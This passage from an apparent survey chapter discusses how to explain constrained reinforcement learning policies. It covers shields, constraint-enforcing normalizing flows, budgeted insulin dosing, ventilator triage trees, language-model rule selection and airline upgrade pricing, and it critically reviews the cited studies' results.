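This method covers requirements that something bad never happens. None of its experiments has a cumulative budget, but it can handle a hard budget if the state includes the remaining budget, because overspending is then an unsafe state like any other. We can try this on the earlier robot, which crosses three rooms and may cause only a limited number of bumps. With a threshold of 0, the minimum budgets for crossing each room slowly or fast determine the classes.

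| Room | No bumps left | One bump left | Two bumps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dangerous | critical | safe |
| 2 | dangerous | safe | safe |
| 3 | critical | safe | safe |

In the two critical cases, the robot may cross only slowly. A tree that used only the room and the number of bumps left would grow with the number of rooms. If the predicates also compare the remaining budget with the minimal budgets, one short tree is enough for any building. The state is safe if the budget covers a fast crossing, critical if it covers only a slow one, and dangerous if it covers neither. The third level can then trace the bumps that could follow a fast crossing to show where a minimal budget comes from.

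An expected budget doesn't fit, because it limits an average over episodes and no single state can violate it.

### One readable step for each constraint

A lookup table can't list every action of a robot that can move any distance in any direction, because there are infinitely many. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, handle such actions by adding one visible step to the policy for each constraint. Their policy is a normalizing flow, a sequence of reversible functions that turns a simple probability distribution into a more complicated one. A neural network proposes a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and each function then moves every possible action into the region that one constraint allows in the current state. The designer writes these functions by hand.

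Training requires the probability density of the final action. Because the functions are reversible, we can calculate it from the density of the proposed action $a_0$ by correcting for how much each function $f_m$ stretches or compresses the space of actions:

$$\log\pi(a_M\mid s)=\log\pi(a_0\mid s)-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial a_{m-1}}\right|.$$

In a simulation, an agent using the method had to move towards a target while avoiding obstacles and keeping its battery above 20%. It learned as quickly as an agent with no constraints and almost never broke a limit, even early in training. An agent trained with a multiplier came close to the best reward only at the end of training, and one with a penalty of 100 for each violation became too cautious to do the task well. Both of these agents often broke the limits at first. The comparison is based on three training runs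 in one simple environment.

Rietz and colleagues argue that explicit constraints are also easier to interpret than penalties. A penalty mixes the limits with the goal inside one opaque network. In their experiment, hitting an obstacle and having a low battery carried the same penalty, so a person can't tell the two apart even from the reward. With a separate function for each constraint, a person can plot the allowed region and see how that constraint changed the action. The plot can also reveal a design mistake, such as an allowed region that includes a collision. The reward function can stay simple because it only has to cover the goal.

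The best argument against the view that constraints make policies harder to interpret is that an explicit constraint leaves less of the agent's behaviour to explain than the realistic alternative does. A designer who needs a robot to avoid obstacles can't leave that requirement out, so the alternative is usually a penalty. A penalty produces similar caution, but the caution is embedded in the network's weights, where it is harder to see, and its strength depends on a number that somebody tuned. Comparing a constrained agent with one that has no limit makes constraints look worse than they are, because the unconstrained agent has an easier job.

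The argument applies most clearly to limits on single steps. The method assumes that the designer knows which actions are allowed in each state and that these actions form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two allowed actions is also allowed. A wall fits this description well because whether a move hits it depends only on the agent's position and movement.

A battery fits less well, because a constraint that only ruled out moves taking the charge below 20% at the next step would have no effect until the charge was almost there, and by then the agent might be far from a charger. Rietz and colleagues therefore designed a function that pulls the agent towards the nearest charging station as its battery runs down. "The agent turned back because its battery was low" is then a true and readable explanation. But the designer decided how early the pull begins, so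 the function contains part of a plan for using the battery as well as the limit. For a hard budget in general, someone would have to work out that plan before writing the function.

The order of the functions matters too. Only the last constraint is strictly guaranteed, because its function can move an action out of the region that an earlier function mapped it into. Suppose a robot on a line can move by anything from −1 to 1. The battery function puts the move between 0.5 and 1, and an obstacle then limits it to at most 0.6. If the obstacle function compresses the whole range evenly, a move of 0.5 becomes 0.2, which violates the battery constraint, although a move of 0.55 would have satisfied both. Rietz and colleagues use the order to set priorities and put obstacles last.

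Reversible functions also have to move actions that were already allowed, because forbidden actions must be mapped into the allowed range without any two actions ending up in the same place. If the final action differs from the network's proposal, that doesn't necessarily mean the proposal broke a limit. A shield is easier to interpret in this respect because it leaves allowed actions unchanged.

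### Explanations that mention safety but not the limit

An explanation can describe a constrained agent without identifying its constraint. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states with a description in English, and each arrow is an action with its probability of leading to the next group. The method then learns to estimate the finished policy's future reward and future safety violations, and adds both estimates to every node. Some of the paper's agents have a second policy that minimises violations and takes over when the estimated risk is too high. For these agents, the graph labels each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices there.

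The label shows that safety was the reason for an action, but not which obstacle or limit was involved, since one risk estimate covers every kind of violation. For an agent with a budget, the label could also give the wrong cause. If the shop's agent refused a first customer worth 4 to save its unit, the graph would label the refusal a task decision, because the component that enforces the limit did not have to intervene.

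The graphs were also not very accurate. They predicted 63% of the original agent's actions, but only 32% to 34% of the actions of three agents with added safety methods. The task and safety labels were right 59% of the time for one agent and 95% for another, but the task policy made most of the second agent's decisions, so labelling everything as a task decision would also have scored well. The error in the risk estimates was as high as 62.8%, and it was below 33.5%, the upper limit stated in the paper's introduction, for only one of the five agents tested.

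In a user study, 270 participants answered questions about what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They saw either the two estimates for individual states, a graph without the estimates, or a graph with them. For agents with a safety method, 69% of answers were correct with the estimates alone, 74% with the graph alone, and 77% with both. The difference between the two graph versions was 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. For agents under attack with no safety method, the two graph versions did equally well. The graph seems to have helped people, but there is little evidence that adding the safety estimates helped further.

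The same study offers only weak support for the idea that separating safety from the task makes an agent easier to explain. With the full explanation, participants answered 81% and 79% of questions correctly about two agents with separate safety policies, and 72% about an agent trained for both aims together. But with the plain graph, they scored higher on the jointly trained agent than on one of the other two. (The paper gives the score for that agent as 40%, although its own averages imply about 68%.) The three training methods also differ in ways other than this separation.

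In SafeRL-Lite, the constraint and the explanation come from different parts of the software. Mishra and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart's speed at or below 0.5. A wrapper around the environment checks each action and can replace one that breaks the limit, but the SHAP values explain only the network's estimates of future reward. The cart's velocity, which the limit applies to, ranks third among the four inputs with an average SHAP value of 0.192, behind the pole's angle (0.416) and velocity (0.312). This ranking doesn't show how much the limit matters, because an agent without a limit also needs the cart's velocity to balance the pole. Training another agent without the limit and comparing the scores would help separate the limit's effect from the demands of balancing. Even then, when the wrapper replaces an action, the scores explain the network's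 estimates and not the replacement. The library also logs the time and severity of every violation, and this log is more informative about the constraint than the SHAP values are.

### Counting who held back

When an agent does nothing, either the policy chose to wait or an enforcing component blocked the action the policy proposed. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records the two cases separately. In one of its tasks, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, under a hard budget of 40 interventions a day. At each step, the policy chooses between doing nothing, a fast-acting dose and a longer-lasting one. One check then cancels any dose that would exceed the remaining budget, and another cancels any dose that could push the patient's glucose too low within the next 30 minutes.

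The system counts how many doses each check blocks. Mguni and colleagues reason that if the budget check keeps blocking doses, the policy hasn't learned when to withhold one. If almost all the blocks come from the glucose check, they conclude that the policy was already using its budget correctly.

A policy can stay within its budget and still spend it badly, so a low count of blocked doses doesn't show that the policy spends its budget well. In one test, a simpler policy gave no insulin for the first 6.25 hours, with its whole budget unspent, while the patient's glucose rose to 255 mg/dL, well above the target range of 70 to 180. The budget check had nothing to block, so its count would have been zero.

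A count of blocks also depends on what the policy proposes. Two agents with a hard budget of 1 can serve the same customers and still have different counts. One receives the stock as an input and proposes a refusal when the unit is gone. The other always proposes to serve the second customer, and the mask blocks the sale if the unit is gone. Across the four possible episodes, each shop refuses four customers, two of them because the stock has run out. The mask blocks no sales for the first agent and two for the second. It would be better to record at every refusal whether a sale was still possible, whatever the policy proposed.

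Even that record would not distinguish between two reasons for the policy's own choices. The insulin agent may wait because a dose would do no good now, or because it will need the dose more later. As with the language-model agents, we can test this by raising the remaining budget in its input. If the agent then gives the dose, it was saving its budget.

In the same paper, Mguni and colleagues also replaced the hard budget with a small penalty and removed the remaining budget from the agent's input. The agent then used 82.6 interventions a day instead of 40, and the patient's glucose was in range 96.7% of the time instead of 91.0%. But an agent trained this way has no limit of 40 for an explanation to cite. Each version was trained only once, on one simulated patient.

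### When the policy adapts to its shield

Explaining a shield shows which actions were available, but the policy still chooses among them. Like the minimal budget, a shield can explain refusals caused by an empty stock, but not those caused by opportunity cost. It fully explains an action only when it leaves the agent one option.

Training behind a shield widens this gap, because the policy can learn to avoid states in which the shield would restrict it. For example, a car's shield might force it to brake behind a slow lorry. After enough training, the car may change lanes long before it gets close, while every action is still allowed. The lane change happens because of the shield, but the shield's trees for that moment show no restriction.

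A policy can also come to rely on its shield. The shop's second agent stays within its budget only because the mask stops it from selling a unit it doesn't have. Training doesn't discourage it from proposing such sales, because a blocked proposal carries no penalty. These proposals therefore aren't reliable evidence of what the agent would do without the mask, or of what it had learned to value. A normalizing flow creates the same problem at every step, because the network learns to make proposals that work well after the flow's functions have changed them.

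*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on the ice with holes, shielded agents learned to reach the goal, while unshielded ones stayed in the safe area near the start. The shield therefore changed the whole route, including moves it would never have blocked. This comparison doesn't show whether the trained agents avoided the holes on their own or relied on the shield when they came close.

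Two further experiments could separate these effects. Switching the shield off in simulation, without retraining, would show how much the policy relies on it. To detect avoidance, we could train several agents with a looser shield and compare their choices with those made under the original shield, in states where both shields allow every action.

We can explain the lane change itself by treating the shield as part of the environment, which gives an ordinary MDP with fewer actions available in some states. The car changed lanes because staying behind the lorry would have led to a state where the shield would let it only brake, which would have earned less reward. This explanation depends on both the shield's rules and the policy's estimates of future reward, and those estimates are still as hard to interpret as the network that produces them.

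## Allocation policies built to be readable

Rules extracted after training may not match the policy, and explaining a shield doesn't explain how the agent chooses among the allowed actions. A designer can avoid both problems by searching for the best policy among those a person can read, such as small decision trees. The policy is then its own exact description, but it may earn less reward than the best policy without this restriction.

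In the shop with a hard budget of 1, the two rules about stock and steps left earn the full 8.5. If the owner allows only one rule built from the same predicates, the best one is to serve customers worth 10 while stock lasts, which earns 7.5. The shop then turns away a second customer worth 4 even when its last unit is unsold.

### Trees for rationing ventilators

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) looked for rules for deciding who gets a ventilator when a hospital runs short (*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*). Doctors would have to apply these rules under stress, and the public would have to be able to debate them, including whether a patient's age should count.

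They used tree policies, which have one decision tree for each period in which doctors decide. The tree asks simple questions about the patient's state, and all patients who reach the same leaf must receive the same treatment. If $T_t(s)$ is the leaf that state $s$ reaches in period $t$, and $h_t$ is the history up to then, a tree policy satisfies

$$T_t(s)=T_t(s')\ \Rightarrow\ \pi_t(a\mid h_t,s)=\pi_t(a\mid h_t,s')\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

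They modelled one patient at a time because a model of every patient and every ventilator would be too large to solve. They represented the shortage through costs, much as a multiplier replaces a budget with a price. A survival costs 1 and a death costs 100, and both figures rise by 10% for each further period on the ventilator. Withholding or withdrawing the ventilator multiplies the cost of a survival by 1.5 and divides the cost of a death by 1.5.

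This factor of 1.5 largely determines who is denied a ventilator. For a patient who would need one for less than 48 hours and has a 99% chance of dying without it, withholding it has an expected cost of about 66. Providing it has an expected cost of $1+99q$, where $q$ is the chance that the patient dies even with it, so the model withholds the ventilator if $q$ is above about 66%. With a factor of 1.25, the threshold would be 79%.

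Grand-Clément and colleagues chose the factors in this calculation themselves, although their simulated results stayed stable over a wide range of values. The calculation doesn't include the number of ventilators, and capacity matters only because doctors start using the tree once every ventilator is in use. The tree contains only the patient's state, so a full explanation of a refusal also has to mention the shortage.

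### Why the best tree may need a memory

Finding the best tree is NP-hard even with a single period, where it is the same problem as finding the best classification tree. Patients' states are the data points, treatments are the labels, and costs are the penalties for wrong labels. The difficulty is in choosing the tree's questions, since once those are fixed, each leaf gets the treatment with the lowest total cost. Ruling out randomness and memory made simple strategies hard to find in a similar way.

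The best tree policy may have to depend on the history, even though the best unrestricted policy doesn't. A tree policy takes the same action in every state in a leaf, so the best action depends on how likely each of those states is, which in turn depends on the history. Suppose the shop's tree for the second step can't split on the stock. Without memory, the best tree policy earns only 7, like the earlier agent that couldn't see its stock. With a record of whether the first customer was served, it can earn the full 8.5.

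The mix of customers at the start can matter too. If the first step's tree has only one leaf, the agent must serve every first customer or none. Waiting is worth 7, so the agent should serve them all if 60% are worth 10, which makes the average 7.6, but none if only 40% are, which makes it 6.4. Limiting a policy's form therefore makes the choice in one state depend on other states, as an expected budget does. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for any given trees, some deterministic tree policy is optimal, so readability alone never requires random choices.

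Guidelines that depend on a patient's whole history would be impractical, so their algorithm searches only for trees without memory. It starts from the last period and works backwards, fitting each tree to the results that the later trees would actually achieve. Solving the unrestricted task first and fitting trees to the solution could go wrong, because that solution's early actions are chosen to suit later actions that are also unrestricted. The backward method doesn't guarantee the best tree either. It chooses each tree before the ones for earlier periods, when how often each state will occur is still unknown, so it gives all states equal weight.

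### How the trees compared with official guidelines

New York State published guidelines in 2015 that sort patients by SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, when they first need a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. Grand-Clément and colleagues tested the guidelines on the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who had received ventilators at hospitals in the Bronx. Of these patients, 543 had died. The researchers simulated the surge with fewer ventilators, assuming that a patient without one would almost always die. The table shows the results for 180 ventilators.

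| Rule for allocating ventilators | Average deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree using only the SOFA score | 574.1 | 31.1 |

The tree avoided about 22% of the extra deaths that occurred under the official guidelines. It is also very simple. It excludes patients who score at least 11 at first or at least 10 at later checks. The official guidelines were stricter at later checks, when they could exclude patients with scores above 7 who weren't improving. Initial exclusions under the guidelines were worse than random, because more than 40% of the patients excluded at that point would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients.

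Adding the patient's age made the tree worse, because the tree then excluded about 234 patients instead of 192. This is useful evidence in the debate over age, and anyone can check that the simpler tree doesn't use it. But the model and the simulation both used data from the same 807 patients, so the results may not carry over to other hospitals or later waves of the disease.

### Rules that a language model proposes

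A fixed tree can't take account of anything its designer left out. Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, instead have a language model write new rules for every decision:

1. The system describes the task, the current state and the limit in words.
2. The language model writes a short note about what matters, followed by five candidate rules, each with a reason why it applies now.
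3. A small neural network selects one of the rules.
4. The language model chooses an action, using the rule, the description of the state and its earlier note.
5. The language model explains the action and scores the rule.

Training changes only the small network, which learns from the sum of the task's reward and the rule's score. The language model, GPT-4o-mini in most experiments, is not trained.

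They tested the method in three simulated environments. In one, officials have a fixed number of heat alerts for the season, which is a hard budget. An alert can reduce hospital admissions, but alerts on consecutive days become less effective. The other two use patient data from Uganda and Boston to simulate a maternity ward with five monitoring devices. Each new patient must get one, so if all five are in use, the agent has to take one from another patient. This limit applies at every moment, but the devices can be reused.

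The method earned more reward in all three environments than the same language model reasoning step by step without a trained selector. It also did better than a version that wrote and followed a single rule, and one whose network selected among free-form notes instead of rules. Each comparison used only three training runs.

In a survey of 40 people, most preferred the method's explanations to those of the step-by-step version. When a larger language model judged the same explanations, its choices matched theirs in all but one case. These results show that the explanations were convincing, but they don't establish whether the explanations were true.

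### Did the rule cause the action?

The rule's score doesn't settle this question. It is based on three yes-or-no answers from the language model: whether the rule alone is enough to work out the best action, whether it is detailed enough for the current state, and whether it fits the action taken. Suppose the rule is to issue an alert when the heat index, a measure of how hot it feels, is above 105°F, and today it is 107°F. The rule could get three yeses even if the language model would have issued the alert without it. The third answer was "yes" at every step of training, so it couldn't be used to distinguish good rules from bad ones.

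The language model can also choose an action without using the rule, because it still has the full description of the state. The rewards are better evidence that the rules matter. Training affects only which rule the network selects, so it can raise the task's reward only if the selected rules change some of the actions. We could find out which actions they change by keeping the state the same, substituting a rule that calls for the opposite action, and counting how often the action changes.

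Even if the rule did cause the action, nothing explains why the network selected that rule. One of the paper's example rules is to issue an alert if the heat index is above the past week's average. Another is not to issue one on a weekday with an index above 95°F unless the weekend forecast is above 100°F. On a Tuesday with a heat index of 97°F, after a cooler week and before a mild weekend, the first rule calls for an alert and the second forbids it. The decision then depends on which rule the network selects, for reasons nobody can read. The candidate rules are also new at every step, so there is no complete list to inspect in advance.

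Only two of the six example rules for heat alerts refer to the number of alerts left, and none refers to how much of the season remains. A rule needs both numbers, as in the shop example, because four alerts may be plenty in the last week of summer but very few at the start. The score gives little incentive to include them, since none of its three questions is about the budget.

### If-then limits on who gets how much

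A constraint can be readable even if the policy isn't. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks under constraints such as "if region A receives more than a certain amount, region B must receive at least a minimum". The condition and the requirement are each a limit on a weighted sum of the average amounts that the regions receive.

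The agent can satisfy such a sentence either by keeping A's share low or by giving B its minimum, so during training the method penalises violations of only one of these conditions at a time. It chooses the condition at random but favours the one with the smaller accumulated penalty. If the method always chose the condition that seemed easier, the agent might keep pursuing one that it can never meet.

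A reader can check the constraint by adding up what each region received, without understanding the network. In simulations of medical supplies in Beijing and pesticide spraying in Canada, the constrained agent's average violation was between 0 and 0.01 on the four tasks with if-then limits, compared with 4.8 to 30.2 for an agent trained without constraints. It still violated the constraints on two further tasks that required both minimum supplies and equal shares, although meeting both requirements may sometimes have been impossible.

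But agents can satisfy the same sentence with different allocations. Suppose B must receive an average of 5 units per episode if A receives an average of more than 10. An agent can satisfy this by giving A exactly 10 units in every episode and B nothing. It can also give A 20 units in half of the episodes and none in the other half, and still give B nothing. A reader should therefore also check whether the agent gave B the required units or kept A's average at 10 or below, and how the amounts varied between episodes.

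### Limits within and between rules

Some requirements concern how rules relate to each other, so a person can check them only by seeing the whole policy. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with such requirements for pricing an airline's seat upgrades. The method uses past bookings to estimate how likely customers are to buy an upgrade at each price, then selects a set of rules so that exactly one applies to each booking. A typical rule sets a price of $650 for a particular route if the customer books within a week of departure and flies on a weekday before 11 a.m. The airline allowed at most 50 rules per market.

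Constraints on single rules limit the number of conditions, forbid some combinations of them, and require each rule to cover enough past bookings. Constraints between rules require, for example, that prices not fall as departure approaches and that two one-way upgrades cost at least as much as a return upgrade. An analyst can verify these requirements by comparing the rules, but can't do this with the heat-alert system because it reveals one rule at a time.

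None of the rules includes the number of remaining seats, which is the scarce resource. The system had no data on remaining seats when it set prices, so Drissi and colleagues instead kept the predicted share of customers buying upgrades close to its past level. The airline also continued to make its own adjustments based on inventory, so the price a customer saw could depend on the remaining seats in ways the rules don't show.

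The rules can also hide what influenced their prices. The purchase estimates use customers' loyalty status and past spending, which the rules may not use. Two customers covered by the same rule therefore get the same price, but that price may reflect the spending habits of people who usually book such flights.

### What readability costs in reward

The ventilator study most directly measures the performance lost by using a readable policy. An unrestricted policy based on the same SOFA scores and costs led to 568.5 deaths with 180 ventilators, 5.6 fewer than the tree. The tree achieved about 61% of the unrestricted policy's improvement over the official guidelines. The true loss could be larger, because the unrestricted policy is optimal only for the model of a single patient, not for a hospital where patients compete for ventilators.

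Tec and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that produces an unreadable network. With equal training, PPO got less reward in all three environments. With 50 times as much training, it did better than their method in both environments with monitoring devices but still worse on heat alerts. The heat-alert result doesn't prove that readable policies sacrifice no reward, because standard algorithms are known to struggle with that task and PPO may have been far from the best policy. In a separate heat-alert test, training without the rule score raised the task's reward only slightly but made the rules much less specific. Rewarding detailed rules therefore seems to reduce performance very little on that task.

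Zhang and colleagues also report much larger losses, which come from the constraints rather than from readability. On one of the medical tasks, for example, the reward fell from −2.7 without constraints to −18.5 with them, mainly because the agent had to distribute more supplies. Both policies were neural networks, so neither was easier to read.

The airline tested the new rules against its old prices for 17 weeks in 12 markets. Upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in a weighted combination of similar markets. (The paper's averages for the first 6 weeks and the last 11, 0.5% and 8.9%, imply about 5.9%.) A readable policy can therefore improve on existing practice, but the trial doesn't measure how much revenue the airline lost by limiting the policy to 50 rules. Drissi and colleagues could estimate that by solving the same problem with a higher limit and comparing the predicted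 revenue. In the shop, allowing a second rule would add 1 to the average reward, and allowing a third would add nothing.
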